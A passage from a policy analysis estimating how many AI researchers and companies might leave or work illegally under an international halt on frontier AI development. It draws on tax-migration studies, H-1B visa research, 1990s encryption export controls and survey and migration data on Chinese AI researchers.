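Suppose half of the 500 critical researchers in the earlier illustrative calculation were foreign, and controls made staying 10 per cent less attractive. The 2016 elasticities imply a loss of about 26 researchers, nearly all foreign. This would be a single lasting fall, whereas the earlier calculation assumed that controls would drive out an extra 20 people every year, or 200 over ten years. For the elasticities to imply a loss of 200, the reward for staying would have to fall by about three-quarters. A ban might well reduce the reward that much for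 someone who cares only about building frontier models, but the tax data include no change of that size, so the elasticities may not hold for one.

A tax is also an imperfect stand-in for controls because it leaves an inventor's job, colleagues and research unchanged, while a ban takes away the work and surveillance can make a person feel like a suspect. The Chinese-origin scientists in Xie and colleagues' survey were worried about prosecution, which a pay rise would not have changed. Controls could therefore drive out more people than a tax with the same financial cost.

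However, a tax is easier to escape than an AI regime would be. An inventor can move to almost any country with lower rates and carry on as before, but an AI researcher would have far fewer places to go.

Employers also influence where inventors work. Akcigit and colleagues found that taxes had more effect on the location of inventors in multinational companies, perhaps because they could transfer to a foreign office without looking for a new job. Taxes had less effect when the company did more of its research in the country where the inventor worked. AI researchers whose laboratory is mostly in one place might be similarly reluctant to leave, but a halt would close that laboratory or give it other work, removing much of their reason to stay.

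### Nationals and foreigners

The other studies also suggest, though less precisely, that foreign-born researchers are more likely to leave. In Levine's surveys, 21 per cent of junior stem cell scientists said that if they moved, they would prefer another country, compared with 7 per cent of junior scientists in other fields. Levine thought this was probably because more of the stem cell scientists came from abroad. Laboratory heads in stem cell research were also more often foreign-born (35 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in other fields), so contacts in their home countries may partly explain their many foreign job offers.

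Foreign-born scientists seem to be attracted mostly to their home countries. Levine's later study, *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists*, found that China appealed to American scientists in many biomedical fields, but its appeal was largely limited to the Chinese diaspora. Most of the people in CNN's tally were also returning to China. Someone who goes home already speaks the language, has the right to live there and often has family there.

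Among researchers who stay, foreign birth makes less difference to how they react. In Jia and colleagues' data, citations fell overall by about as much for Asian scientists with Chinese collaborators as for non-Asian ones. But citations to NIH-funded work fell almost twice as much for the Asian scientists, and those of Chinese heritage described more fear in interviews. Jia and colleagues inferred ethnicity from surnames, so the Asian group includes many people born in the United States, and the result is weak evidence about immigrants.

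If foreign researchers are the most likely to leave, the number who take frontier work out of a regime depends heavily on whether their home countries have joined it. The MIRI coalition would have China as a founding member, so it would already include the home country of many of these researchers. It could reduce talent flight further by recruiting the other countries its foreign researchers come from, even those with little AI industry.

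## Offshore offices, remote work and private projects

Companies can move research abroad without any researcher emigrating. For example, a company that cannot bring an engineer to California may hire them in Toronto instead. Economists have measured this kind of move by studying American visa limits.

### Jobs that follow refused visas

The H-1B visa lets American employers hire foreign graduates for up to six years, and technology companies are its main users. The annual limit on new visas for companies fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in the 2004 fiscal year because a temporary increase had expired. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2020) uses this drop to test whether multinationals that could not get visas hired abroad instead.

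Glennon compared companies that had relied heavily on H-1B workers with companies that had used few. Both groups had access to cheaper communications and growing numbers of graduates in India and China, so if the heavy users expanded abroad faster once the visa limit fell, the visas were the likely reason. Employment at the heavy users' foreign affiliates rose 27 per cent more than at those of the other companies, according to NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020), a summary of the study. Heavy users might have had other reasons to expand abroad, so she also used the visa lotteries of 2007 and 2008. Applications had exceeded the limit within days, and the government drew the winners at random, so a company's success in the lottery did not depend on its plans for foreign offices.

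On average, companies hired 0.4 people abroad for every visa the government refused. The most globalised companies, which already had many foreign offices, hired 0.9. The jobs went mainly to China, India and Canada, and research-intensive work moved the most. The person hired abroad is not necessarily the one who was refused a visa, but Glennon told PBS News that companies commonly place that person in an office in another country (Grabenstein, 2026, *Trump says skilled foreign workers take jobs away from Americans*).

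The large AI developers probably resemble Glennon's most globalised companies. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London. But a visa limit leaves the work legal, whereas the MIRI draft's do-not-assist obligation would stop a company from moving banned research to its own foreign office. The figure of 0.9 is therefore a better guide to rules that restrict people but not companies. If the United States barred foreign nationals from frontier laboratories on security grounds, many of them would probably keep working for the same employer from abroad.

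A researcher who transferred this way would keep far more of their output than one who emigrated to a country with few chips. Someone who moved to their own company's London office could still use its data centres over the internet and might lose almost no output, whereas the earlier illustrative calculation assumed that emigrants would lose nine-tenths of theirs.

### The $100,000 fee

In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker they brought from abroad. Twenty states sued, and Judge Leo Sorokin ruled in their favour in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*. *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (Raymond, 2026) reports that in July an appeals court refused to suspend his ruling. Trump still renewed the blocked fee in September for another year. He cited a large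 fall in registrations from outsourcing firms, according to *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee for another year* (Kulkarni, 2026).

The fee mostly missed the kind of people who build frontier models. It did not apply to anyone already in the United States on another visa, such as a foreign student finishing a doctorate. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee and Wage-Weighted Lottery* (2026) estimates that it covered 60 per cent of all registrations but only 16 per cent of those for Chinese nationals and 6.5 per cent of those for former students. One in a hundred of the workers it covered had a doctorate. For an AI laboratory paying a researcher $2 million a year, the fee would add 5 per cent to the first year's cost.

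A replacement fee could apply to more of them. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes charging $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual limit, including those for foreign students already in the United States. The best-funded laboratories could easily afford it, but a start-up might prefer to hire in Canada.

Economists disagree about how many ordinary employers would pay the H-1B fee. *The H-1B Wage Gap, Visa Fees, and Employer Demand* (Borjas, 2026) finds that H-1B workers earn about 15 per cent less than comparable Americans. This saves an employer more than $100,000 over six years, so Borjas expects a fee of that size to reduce demand only a little. *Immigrant-Native Wage Gaps and Immigration Tariffs* (Clemens, 2026) finds that H-1B workers earn about 6 per cent more. Clemens attributes the gap in an earlier version of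 Borjas's paper to errors such as not accounting for new arrivals' shorter time in the job than the Americans they are compared with. He also points out that Borjas was working at the White House when it created the fee. The Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates that employers would pay for 56 per cent of the workers the fee covers if they save on wages, and for 30 per cent if they save nothing.

Even if 42 per cent of the entries disappeared, as Penn Wharton's lower figure implies, the number of H-1B workers might not fall. About 450,000 people a year have competed for 85,000 visas, so there would still be about three candidates for each visa. The fee would change who came more than how many came. Glennon studied a change in the number of visas, so her ratios cannot be used to predict the fee's effect on offshoring.

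Indian hiring figures don't help much either. Reuters' *Trump's H-1B curbs speed US work shift to India* (2025) quoted forecasts that the fee would move important work to the roughly 1,700 offices that foreign companies run there. Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Netflix and Alphabet hired more than 32,000 people in India in 2025, 18 per cent more than the year before, according to Nearshore Americas. But the fee existed for only the last few months of that year, and companies had been expanding in India long before it. Atul Vashistha, an industry executive quoted in the same article, doubted that the fee was driving the growth.

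### Encryption code written abroad

In the 1990s some American companies obtained encryption software from abroad because the United States restricted its export. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government classified it as a munition, and for years readily approved exports only of weak versions with 40-bit keys. A personal computer could break such a key in about a month, according to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005). Each extra bit doubles the work of breaking a key, and by the late 1990s customers wanted 128-bit keys.

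The controls applied to code that left the United States, so an American company could sell strong encryption to the rest of the world if foreigners wrote it abroad. Sun Microsystems announced in 1997 that it would sell software from Elvis+, a Russian company. RSA, the leading American supplier, acquired a Japanese subsidiary that was not subject to the American rules, according to Computerwoche, a trade paper. Schneier on Security's *International Cryptography* lists several such purchases, including RSA's purchase of the rights to an Australian product.

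American rules also forbade citizens to give foreign developers technical help with encryption that the controls would have covered. This ban was a narrow forerunner of MIRI's do-not-assist obligation. It gave companies a reason to buy finished work from foreigners instead of sending their own programmers overseas, and most of the known cases follow that pattern. The expertise that grew abroad came largely from foreigners.

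Nobody seems to have counted how much code American companies obtained this way. Computerwoche wrote that a significant part of advanced encryption research moved to countries such as Finland, Russia and Ireland, but gave no figures. The best survey, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), covers foreign products of every origin. It found 805 products from 35 countries, 22 per cent more than in December 1997, and at least 167 of them used strong encryption. An industry group campaigning against the controls paid for part of the survey. Many of the products would also have existed without the controls, since the internet was creating demand for encryption everywhere.

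Foreign competitors probably gained more from the controls than offshore subsidiaries did. Hoffman and colleagues quote an official advisory committee on Brokat, a German company that hardly existed in 1994. It offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American web browsers. By 1998, without any American programmers having to emigrate, it had 250 employees and half the European market for internet banking software.

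The Clinton administration announced in September 1999 that it would lift most of the controls, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes heavy lobbying by industry and privacy groups, and a bill to loosen the controls had passed through five House committees. Diffie and Landau attribute the change mainly to the growth of the internet and of open-source software, whose code anyone could download and modify. They add that the government wanted to buy secure commercial products and feared the courts would strike down the controls as a limit on free speech. Both worked for Sun and would have known about its arrangement with Elvis+, but they do not list offshore coding as a cause. Offshore coding may have helped lobbyists argue that the controls were futile, but it was at most a secondary influence.

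Encryption was also much easier to move than frontier AI. A few good programmers with ordinary computers could write a competitive product in Moscow or Brisbane, whereas a frontier model needs a large supply of scarce chips. The political lesson may apply better to AI. American software companies stayed at home and pointed to the sales they were losing to firms like Brokat until the government relented. AI companies under a national ban could make the same argument without moving any researchers abroad.

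### Whether a whole company could leave

The companies themselves would find it much harder to leave. In 2026 *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the Californian AI safety group Redwood Research, set out how the American government could stop them. The paper assumes that a company wants to escape the government's power altogether, so it would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it and could no longer depend on American cloud providers.

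The president already controls the export of AI chips. Shipping a chip out of the country counts as an export even if the owner keeps it, so a company would need permission to move its own hardware abroad. Smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time, but a frontier company would have to move millions, most of them in data centres that officials can easily watch. Buying replacements abroad would also be difficult, because the government could threaten to deny American equipment and software to any chip manufacturer that supplied the company.

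The president could block the money under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets him freeze assets and forbid transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. He must first declare an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, but he does not need a vote in Congress. Almost every large international bank does business in the United States and would have to refuse to serve the company, which would then struggle even to pay salaries. The same powers could cover the transfer of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. If the company transferred them anyway, its leaders could go to prison.

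Redwood expects the courts to accept all this. It argues that a recent ruling against Trump's tariffs does not apply, because a tariff is a tax and a ban on transactions is not. But in 2020 two judges blocked restrictions on TikTok imposed under the emergency law, partly because that law exempts the exchange of information. A company's lawyers would surely make the same argument about model weights, so the legal case for stopping physical chips is much stronger than for stopping files.

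Redwood's argument also depends on the government wanting to stop the company. Redwood thinks any administration would, since officials of both parties regard the American lead in AI as a matter of national security. A government that had just imposed a halt seems even more likely to want this. A company might do better to move before the government imposed the rules, but China's obstruction of the Manus sale suggests that a government can still make trouble for a company that has moved abroad.

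Redwood concedes that its measures "probably don't prevent individuals leaving with their private money". The emergency law exempts ordinary travel and living expenses. Some founders and early employees of AI companies are billionaires, so a small group could pay for a laboratory abroad without loans or outside investors. But much of their wealth is in shares of the companies they would be leaving, and a halt would make those shares worth far less.

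According to Redwood, such a group would probably fail because what its members remembered would not be enough to compete with the American companies they had left. This gives a company good reason to stay while its rivals are still working. Under a halt, the rivals would have stopped too, and the emigrants would not have to catch up with anyone. They would still be short of chips, so Redwood's conclusion would depend much more on chip controls under a halt than it does today.

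Companies have also threatened to leave in order to influence a law. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later, after European politicians objected, he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. Later that year it opened an office in Dublin.

Altman was talking about withdrawing a product from European customers. OpenAI's researchers were mostly in San Francisco, and none of them would have had to move. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether a company would relocate its research, but it suggests that legislators should discount such threats when the company would lose a large market by carrying them out. Redwood goes further and argues that American companies cannot credibly threaten to leave the United States.

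### Private projects inside the regime

If a company cannot leave and a researcher does not want to, they could continue the work illegally at home. At the $2 million a year per researcher assumed earlier, a team of 50 would cost $100 million a year, excluding chips. Many wealthy people could afford that, but ordinary investors expect a product that can be sold. A company could not openly sell a model that it was a crime to build, so most commercial funding would probably disappear.

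The remaining backers would need another reason. One might expect the halt to collapse within a few years and want a head start. Another might believe that superintelligence would cure diseases and that governments had no right to delay it. A criminal group might want a model for its own use. A government could pay for a project on its own territory while claiming to know nothing about it, as Germany did with arms work under the Versailles treaty. A government is the most worrying backer because it could supply chips and protect the staff from its own police.

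Legal private employers have often drawn scientists away from universities and government laboratories. In 2015 Uber hired about 40 people from a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University to develop self-driving cars. The centre had a technical staff of little more than 100. Uber reportedly offered some of them twice their salaries and large bonuses. Its new laboratory was in the same city, so the researchers could change employers without moving.

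The geneticist Craig Venter left the US National Institutes of Health in 1992, when a venture capitalist offered him about $70 million to set up his own institute. Six years later he became head of Celera, a company founded to sequence the human genome faster than the government's project. In 2000 the two sides jointly announced their first drafts. Celera could compete with a large public programme partly because its parent company made the sequencing machines. A private AI project would need a similarly reliable supply of chips, which a regime that controlled chip sales could deny it.

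Both employers offered more than money. Uber's recruits could tell their friends where they worked, and Venter became famous. An illegal project could pay well and let people continue the research they were trained for, but it would expose them to prison and leave a gap in their careers that they could not explain. Someone who could earn $1 million a year in a legal job might want many times that to take the risk, though others might work unpaid if they cared enough about the result.

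Lawful employers could also hire the best people away from an official frontier project, especially if the project paid civil service salaries, which rarely exceed about $200,000 a year. The government could prevent this by paying more.

Scientists have occasionally joined illegal private projects. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited graduates of leading universities, including a chemist who made the nerve gas sarin, which the cult used to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Members did not work for high salaries, and many had given their possessions to the cult. Its biological weapons programme, led by a man who had studied virology at Kyoto University, caused no known deaths. Aum shows that a private group can attract capable scientists to a terrible purpose. But it found only a few, and they succeeded with a chemical weapon that governments had been making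 since the 1930s, whereas a frontier AI project would have to do something new.

The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui seems to have acted mainly from ambition. In 2018 he announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. His university said he had hidden the work from it. A court sentenced him to three years in prison and convicted two colleagues. He had prepared videos and a conference talk because he expected the world to admire what he had done. A researcher who wanted to be known as the first to build superintelligence would have the same reason to announce it, though by then it might be too late to intervene.

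## What AI researchers say about moving and where they have gone

Researchers who rejected a halt could look for a lawful job abroad, which would usually be safer than working on an illegal project at home. Social scientists have surveyed AI researchers about how likely they are to move and why (stated preference), and others have recorded where researchers actually went (revealed preference). In the surveys, AI researchers seem ready to leave at short notice, but the records show that most of those already working in the United States stay for years.

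### A survey of 524 conference authors

The most detailed answers come from *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021), which reports a survey from September and October 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared. The survey went to 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 completed it, including 209 who lived in the United States and only 21 who lived in China. The respondents had less influential publications than a sample of people who did not reply, and were more likely to work at universities. The results are therefore less informative about the company staff who train frontier models, whom the proposed controls would affect most.

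Respondents saw a list of countries and ticked each one they thought they had more than a 25 per cent chance of moving to within three years. Among those living elsewhere, 58 per cent ticked the United States, 35 per cent the United Kingdom, 28 per cent Canada, 25 per cent Switzerland and 16 per cent France. China was not in the top five, but 53 per cent of the respondents with a first degree from China ticked it. The survey may understate the appeal of Germany, India and the Gulf states because they were not on the list and respondents had to write them in.

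Even the Americans' answers suggest a restless profession. Only 37 per cent of US residents ticked no country at all, and the other 63 per cent gave themselves more than a one-in-four chance of moving to at least one. If those odds were accurate, the share of US residents who would leave within three years was at least:

0.63 × 0.25 ≈ 0.16

That is more than 5 per cent a year without any controls. The earlier illustrative calculation assumed a rate of 6 per cent a year, and applied that rate only after a regime had begun to register and interview people. In China, Switzerland, Canada and the United Kingdom, more than 80 per cent of residents selected at least one country.

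Zwetsloot and his co-authors also asked respondents what mattered when they thought about working in another country. Good professional opportunities mattered to 91 per cent, lifestyle and culture to 79 per cent, the destination's political climate to 66 per cent, and friends or family there to 60 per cent. Just under half mentioned easy immigration or incentives to move. Immigration difficulties where they already lived were mentioned by 24 per cent of all respondents and 40 per cent of US residents whose first degree came from another country.

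People could tick as many reasons as they liked, so these percentages show how many researchers care about each reason but not how much. A researcher who ticked both career and family might still refuse any job that took the children away from their grandparents. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite another survey, of people with AI doctorates from American universities. Among those who had chosen to leave the country, 57 per cent rated family and friends abroad as highly relevant and 58 per cent said the same of job opportunities. Family therefore seems to matter about as much as work to people who actually leave, although it came well behind work when people imagined leaving.

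A 2012 poll of *Nature* readers, which Zwetsloot and his co-authors also cite, suggests that good science alone attracts few people. More than 60 per cent of the 2,314 respondents expected China to be doing the best work in biology and physical science by 2020, but only 8 per cent said they would move there.

### Nature's 2025 poll

*Nature* polled its American readers again in March 2025, after the Trump administration had cut research budgets and dismissed government scientists. Of the roughly 1,650 people who answered, 75 per cent said they were considering leaving the country because of the disruption, according to Eos' *Majority of Polled Scientists Considering Leaving United States Signaling Brain Drain*. The share was 79 per cent among postgraduate researchers. Many respondents preferred countries where they already had collaborators, friends or family, or knew the language, according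 to *Nature*'s article, quoted in Joe.My.God.'s *POLL* (2025).

*Nature*'s poll was open to anyone who saw it on the journal's website, in its newsletter or on social media. A scientist who had just lost a grant had much more reason to answer than one whose laboratory was running normally. One of the journal's editors told McClatchy News, whose report appeared in Mahoning Matters, that the respondents were not a representative sample. "Considering leaving" is also a much weaker statement than a 25 per cent chance of moving within three years, because it gives no date or destination.

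Neither survey asked about a compulsory register, interviews with foreign officials, permission to travel or a ban on the respondent's own work. Their findings on why researchers move and where they go probably apply to such controls better than their findings on how likely researchers are to move. Someone who wants to live near family in Toronto will still want to under a treaty, but the chance of going depends on what staying offers, and a ban would make staying much less attractive. Many of *Nature*'s respondents feared losing their research, which puts them closer to this position than the 2019 group. But they could hope to continue it at a well-equipped Canadian university, and a broad treaty would probably close that option to AI researchers.

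### What became of 100 Chinese researchers in the United States

To find out whether AI researchers born in China were going home, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, went back to a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 NeurIPS conference. Exactly 100 of them had taken their first degree in China and were working at American institutions at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten worked for Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. If the same proportion left every year, the yearly rate was:

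1 − 0.87^(1/6) ≈ 0.023

So about 2 per cent left each year, or slightly fewer counting only those who went to China. With a sample of 100, the true rate for this kind of researcher could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3.9 per cent. That is consistent with the earlier illustrative calculation, which assumed that 2 per cent would leave without controls. The rate may well be lower for American-born researchers, as few of them have a second country where they already know the language and have relatives.

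Chinese researchers in the US had fairly strong reasons to leave during these years. The China Initiative had made many Chinese scientists afraid of prosecution, visa renewals were slow, and some engineers told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officials had confiscated and searched their own or their friends' devices. Jobs in China also improved greatly. Sheehan told KrASIA in *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* that there had been very few chances to do leading AI work in China five or ten years earlier, but many by 2025. However, pandemic travel restrictions made moving difficult for part of the period, and flights between the two countries remained scarce after the restrictions ended.

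The researchers' own odds had been much higher. In the 2019 survey, 53 per cent of respondents with Chinese first degrees gave themselves more than a 25 per cent chance of moving to China. If those odds were accurate, at least 13 per cent of them would go within three years. The rate that Sheehan and Zhuang observed amounts to about 5 per cent in three years. The groups differ somewhat because some of the survey's respondents lived in Europe or elsewhere, but the stated odds seem to have been at least two and a half times too high. That gap between what people said and what they did is much smaller than among the Soviet biologists. AI researchers may have judged their chances better because they were thinking about jobs they could get.

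Sheehan and Zhuang compared only two dates, so they could not tell whether departures were speeding up. The six-year average would have been the same if 1 per cent had left in each of the first three years and 3.6 per cent in each of the next three. Anyone who left and came back between the two dates would also appear to have stayed.

They describe the ten who went to China as having unusual influence. Five became professors at leading universities, two took senior posts at large technology companies and two founded companies. Of the 87 who stayed, 40 became professors, a similar share, but only three started companies in the United States. Two founders are too few for a firm conclusion, though it would make sense if people who wanted to run their own company were the most willing to move.

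One of the two was Yang Zhilin, who finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019 and could have worked for Apple or continued in research at Stanford, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). His supervisor recalled him saying that he would regret it for the rest of his life if he did not try starting a company. He went back to China and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download. No American rule had stopped him from doing AI research, so he belongs in the 2 per cent that a regime would lose anyway.

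### What "30 to 1" counts

In October 2026 the *New York Times* reported a figure that appears to contradict the stories about researchers returning to China. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, "only one in China made the opposite journey", according to The Straits Times' reprint, *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Other newspapers presented this as a migration figure. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers in America, one researcher made "the reverse move from the United States to China". A reader could easily conclude that hardly anyone was going back.

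In the original study, Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), Damien Ma and Binyi Yang examined more than 10,000 authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. They recorded where each author works and treated the country of their first degree as their origin. The ratio compares Chinese-origin authors working in the United States with American-origin authors working in China. Both are stocks, the number of people in a place at one time, rather than flows, the number who move during a period. Ma and Yang label their ratio a balance of "talent flows", which probably encouraged people to misread it as a measure of movement.

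This ratio does not count a Chinese researcher's return from California as a move to China, because the researcher's origin is Chinese. Yang Zhilin would count as a Chinese-origin researcher in China, just like someone who had never left. The figure therefore shows that very few people educated in America work in China, but not whether Chinese researchers are going home.

The ratio also depends on a very small number of American-origin researchers in China. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports a sample of 10,280. Of these, 57 per cent had Chinese first degrees, and 31 per cent of that group, or about 1,800 people, worked outside China. Even if all of them were in the United States, a ratio of 30 to 1 would mean only about 60 American-origin researchers in China. Some of these may be Chinese citizens who took their first degree in the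 United States and then went home. In 2022 the ratio was 46 to 1, but that study used a much smaller sample, so the change could be due to chance.

The Carnegie Endowment study also reports that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures also appear to be stocks rather than counts of moves made that year. The United States employed 34 per cent of the 10,280 authors and had educated 13 per cent. The difference of 21 per cent is about 2,160 people, almost exactly the reported gain. Many of them probably arrived ten or twenty years ago.

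Where researchers work has changed quickly. China employed 41 per cent of the authors in 2025, up from 27 per cent in 2022, while the American share fell from 46 to 34 per cent. Yet China has recruited few people from other countries. About 39 per cent of all the authors were of Chinese origin and worked in China, which is roughly 95 per cent of those working there. If the United States alone banned frontier work, China would be an obvious destination for researchers who grew up there, but this evidence suggests it would struggle to attract others.

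### The fall in migration to the United States

Another widely quoted figure does measure movement. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017 and by 80 per cent in the last year, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a summary from Stanford University's institute for AI research. The chart beside this statement shows net flow, meaning arrivals minus departures, and Stanford HAI's full *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) defines the figure the same way. Net flow can fall by 80 per cent even if arrivals fall much less.

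The report gives the net flow for the United States as 324.6 at its peak in 2022 and 26.0 in 2025. Each value is a 12-month rolling average, apparently of monthly head counts, since the 2025 values for all 21 countries are multiples of one-twelfth. If so, the United States gained about 3,900 people in the peak year and about 310 in 2025. The 2025 gain is very small compared with the 220,520 AI authors and inventors the report counts there.

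This can happen without any rise in departures. Suppose that 2 per cent of those 220,520 people leave every year, the rate that Sheehan and Zhuang found for their group. That would be about 4,400 departures a year. For the net gain to fall from 3,900 to 310, arrivals would have to fall from about 8,300 to 4,700:

8,300 − 4,400 = 3,900

4,700 − 4,400 = 300

Arrivals would then have fallen by 43 per cent, a serious decline but much smaller than 89 per cent. The real departure rate for this much larger group is unknown, so the shares of the change due to fewer arrivals and to more departures are also unknown.

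India's figures suggest that arrivals matter a great deal. India used to lose far more AI talent than any other country on the chart, but by 2025 its net loss was only about 200 people a year. Many Indians who would once have gone to the United States were apparently staying at home, though some of the change could come from Indians returning. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* dates the start of the American decline to late 2022. If the 80 per cent fall in the last year refers to the same series, the monthly net gain was about 130 a year earlier, so roughly two-thirds of the decline since the peak happened before 2025, too early for the Trump administration's visa rules and budget cuts to have caused it.

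The data come from Zeki, a company that tracks AI talent outside China. The chart has no line for China, and the published definition does not make clear whether a researcher who moves from Seattle to Beijing is counted as a departure or left out of the data. If such researchers are left out, the American figure misses the moves that most worry American officials.

The same chart shows that some possible host countries attract few researchers. Saudi Arabia had a net gain of about 37 people in 2025 and the United Arab Emirates about 31, although both are rich and eager to build an AI industry. Singapore had a net loss of about 31. A ban elsewhere might send these countries many more applicants, but so far money alone has not brought large numbers of researchers to the Gulf.

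### Researchers going back to China

Reports from 2026 describe more people returning to China. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number of AI researchers who have gone back. One of the most prominent is Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at the Chinese technology company Tencent. In science generally, Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) counted more than a dozen very well-known Chinese scientists who had left American posts for China so far that year. These accounts, like the stories of Qian Xuesen and Kurt Tank, don't include the people who stayed.

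The data for all sciences together are better. Stanford SCCEI reports that the number of scientists returning to China each year rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, and that more than half of the returnees came from the United States. The number of Chinese scientists abroad also grew over those years, so an individual's chance of returning rose more slowly than the number of returnees. Between 2003 and 2022, the strongest performers among Chinese scientists in the United States became about three percentage points more likely to return, relative to weaker ones. People designing a control regime should therefore not assume that the researchers who leave will be the ones easiest to spare.

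A doctoral student in Texas told KrASIA that about 70 per cent of the AI researchers he knew stayed in the United States and 30 per cent returned to China. His estimate does not necessarily conflict with a departure rate of 2 per cent a year, because many moves happen at graduation, when students have to choose a job and a visa. Most of the 100 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample had probably settled into careers by the end of the six years, and people with tenure or a mortgage move less readily. If controls began today, the most mobile researchers would be those about to finish a doctorate.

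The returnees give ordinary reasons. According to AI Directory's *China draws AI researchers back from Silicon Valley*, recruiters told the *Financial Times* that pay in China could be higher after tax and living costs, and some returnees mentioned safety and their children's schooling. Long-term American visas had also come to seem less certain. *China in Transition*, from the Japanese research institute RIETI, adds that the Chinese government appeals to cultural identity and offers returnees higher social status as well as money. None of these accounts mentions researchers whom the United States had forbidden to work on AI, so they provide little evidence of how such people would behave.

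*The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), a report by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, quotes a researcher named Li who expects restrictions to make students and mid-career engineers less mobile, while founders and elite researchers may still have the money and contacts to cross borders. If Li is right, measures that only made travel inconvenient would mostly stop people whose departure would matter little.

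### How the figures fit together

The numbers seem to conflict mainly because they describe different groups and different kinds of change.

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 100 left in six years | Departures of Chinese-origin researchers who worked in the United States in 2019 | People who arrived later or never came |
| 69% of Chinese-origin authors worked in China in 2025 | A stock of people who never left and people who returned | When anyone moved |
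| 30 to 1 | Chinese-origin authors in the United States for each American-origin author in China | Chinese researchers who went home |
| 26 a month in 2025 | Arrivals in the United States minus departures | The size of each flow, and possibly moves to China |

Researchers who never went to the United States account for most of China's rise. China employed 11 per cent of NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 41 per cent in 2025. In Sheehan and Zhuang's study, the ten people who went back to China were 1.5 per cent of the 675 authors in the 2019 sample. Students who had not yet published at the conference may also have returned, but they are unlikely to account for most of the increase.

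Two other changes had a much larger effect. Chinese universities educated 29 per cent of the authors in 2019 and 57 per cent in 2025, and more of those graduates stayed in China. The share working there was 37 per cent in 2019, according to Sheehan and Zhuang, and 69 per cent in 2025. Had it stayed at 37 per cent, Chinese-origin researchers working in China would have made up 21 per cent of all authors in 2025 instead of 39 per cent. About three-fifths of the Chinese graduates did their further studies in China, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, so many never had an American career to give up.

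The United States has not lost the Chinese researchers it already had. Among authors working there, the share with Chinese first degrees rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. A smaller share of all Chinese graduates came, but there were many more graduates. IANS adds that the latest visa restrictions and budget cuts may not yet show in these data, because many of the researchers in the 2025 sample chose the United States years earlier.

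Applying these figures to the proposed controls also requires deciding who counts as an AI researcher. 凤凰网 cites an estimate by the company Digital Science of 14,000 active AI researchers in the United States, while the Stanford HAI report counts almost 16 times as many authors and inventors. The MIRI drafters estimated 5,000 technical staff at the top companies worldwide. The conference samples are closer than the broader counts to the group a regime would monitor, but they mostly consist of different people. Companies no longer publish much of their most valuable research, so an engineer who knows how to train a frontier model may not have written a conference paper for years.

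### Which reasons for staying the controls would affect

Professional opportunity came first in the survey, and a ban would affect it most directly. The 87 researchers who remained in the United States could work at Google or teach at a leading university, and at least some were free to build the most advanced models in the world. Under a ban, a researcher who cared mainly about that work would lose the best reason to stay. The 2 per cent departure rate was measured where the work is legal, so it would be a mistake to use it to forecast departures under a ban.

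Emigration would probably rise most if China stayed outside the regime, because Chinese-origin researchers could then find frontier jobs in the country where their families live. If China joined, the regime would cover the United States and China, where 75 per cent of the 2025 NeurIPS authors worked. After the United States, the most popular destinations in the 2019 survey were the United Kingdom, Canada, Switzerland and France. Most of these are close American allies that would probably come under heavy pressure to join.

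Family and way of life would still keep many people where they are, because registration and interviews would not change where a researcher's parents live or where the children go to school. A foreign researcher's parents, though, may live in a country outside the regime. Of the authors working in the United States in 2019, 31 per cent had taken their first degree there, 27 per cent in China, and 11 per cent each in Europe and India. A regime that covered all four places would include the home countries of about 80 per cent of them.

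The mix may be different in the laboratories. According to 凤凰网, *The Economist* found that 15 per cent of the contributors to GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, and a leaked list suggested that half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. A government planning controls would need to know the origins of the few hundred people it most wanted to keep, and it could learn this much more reliably from their employers than from conference papers.

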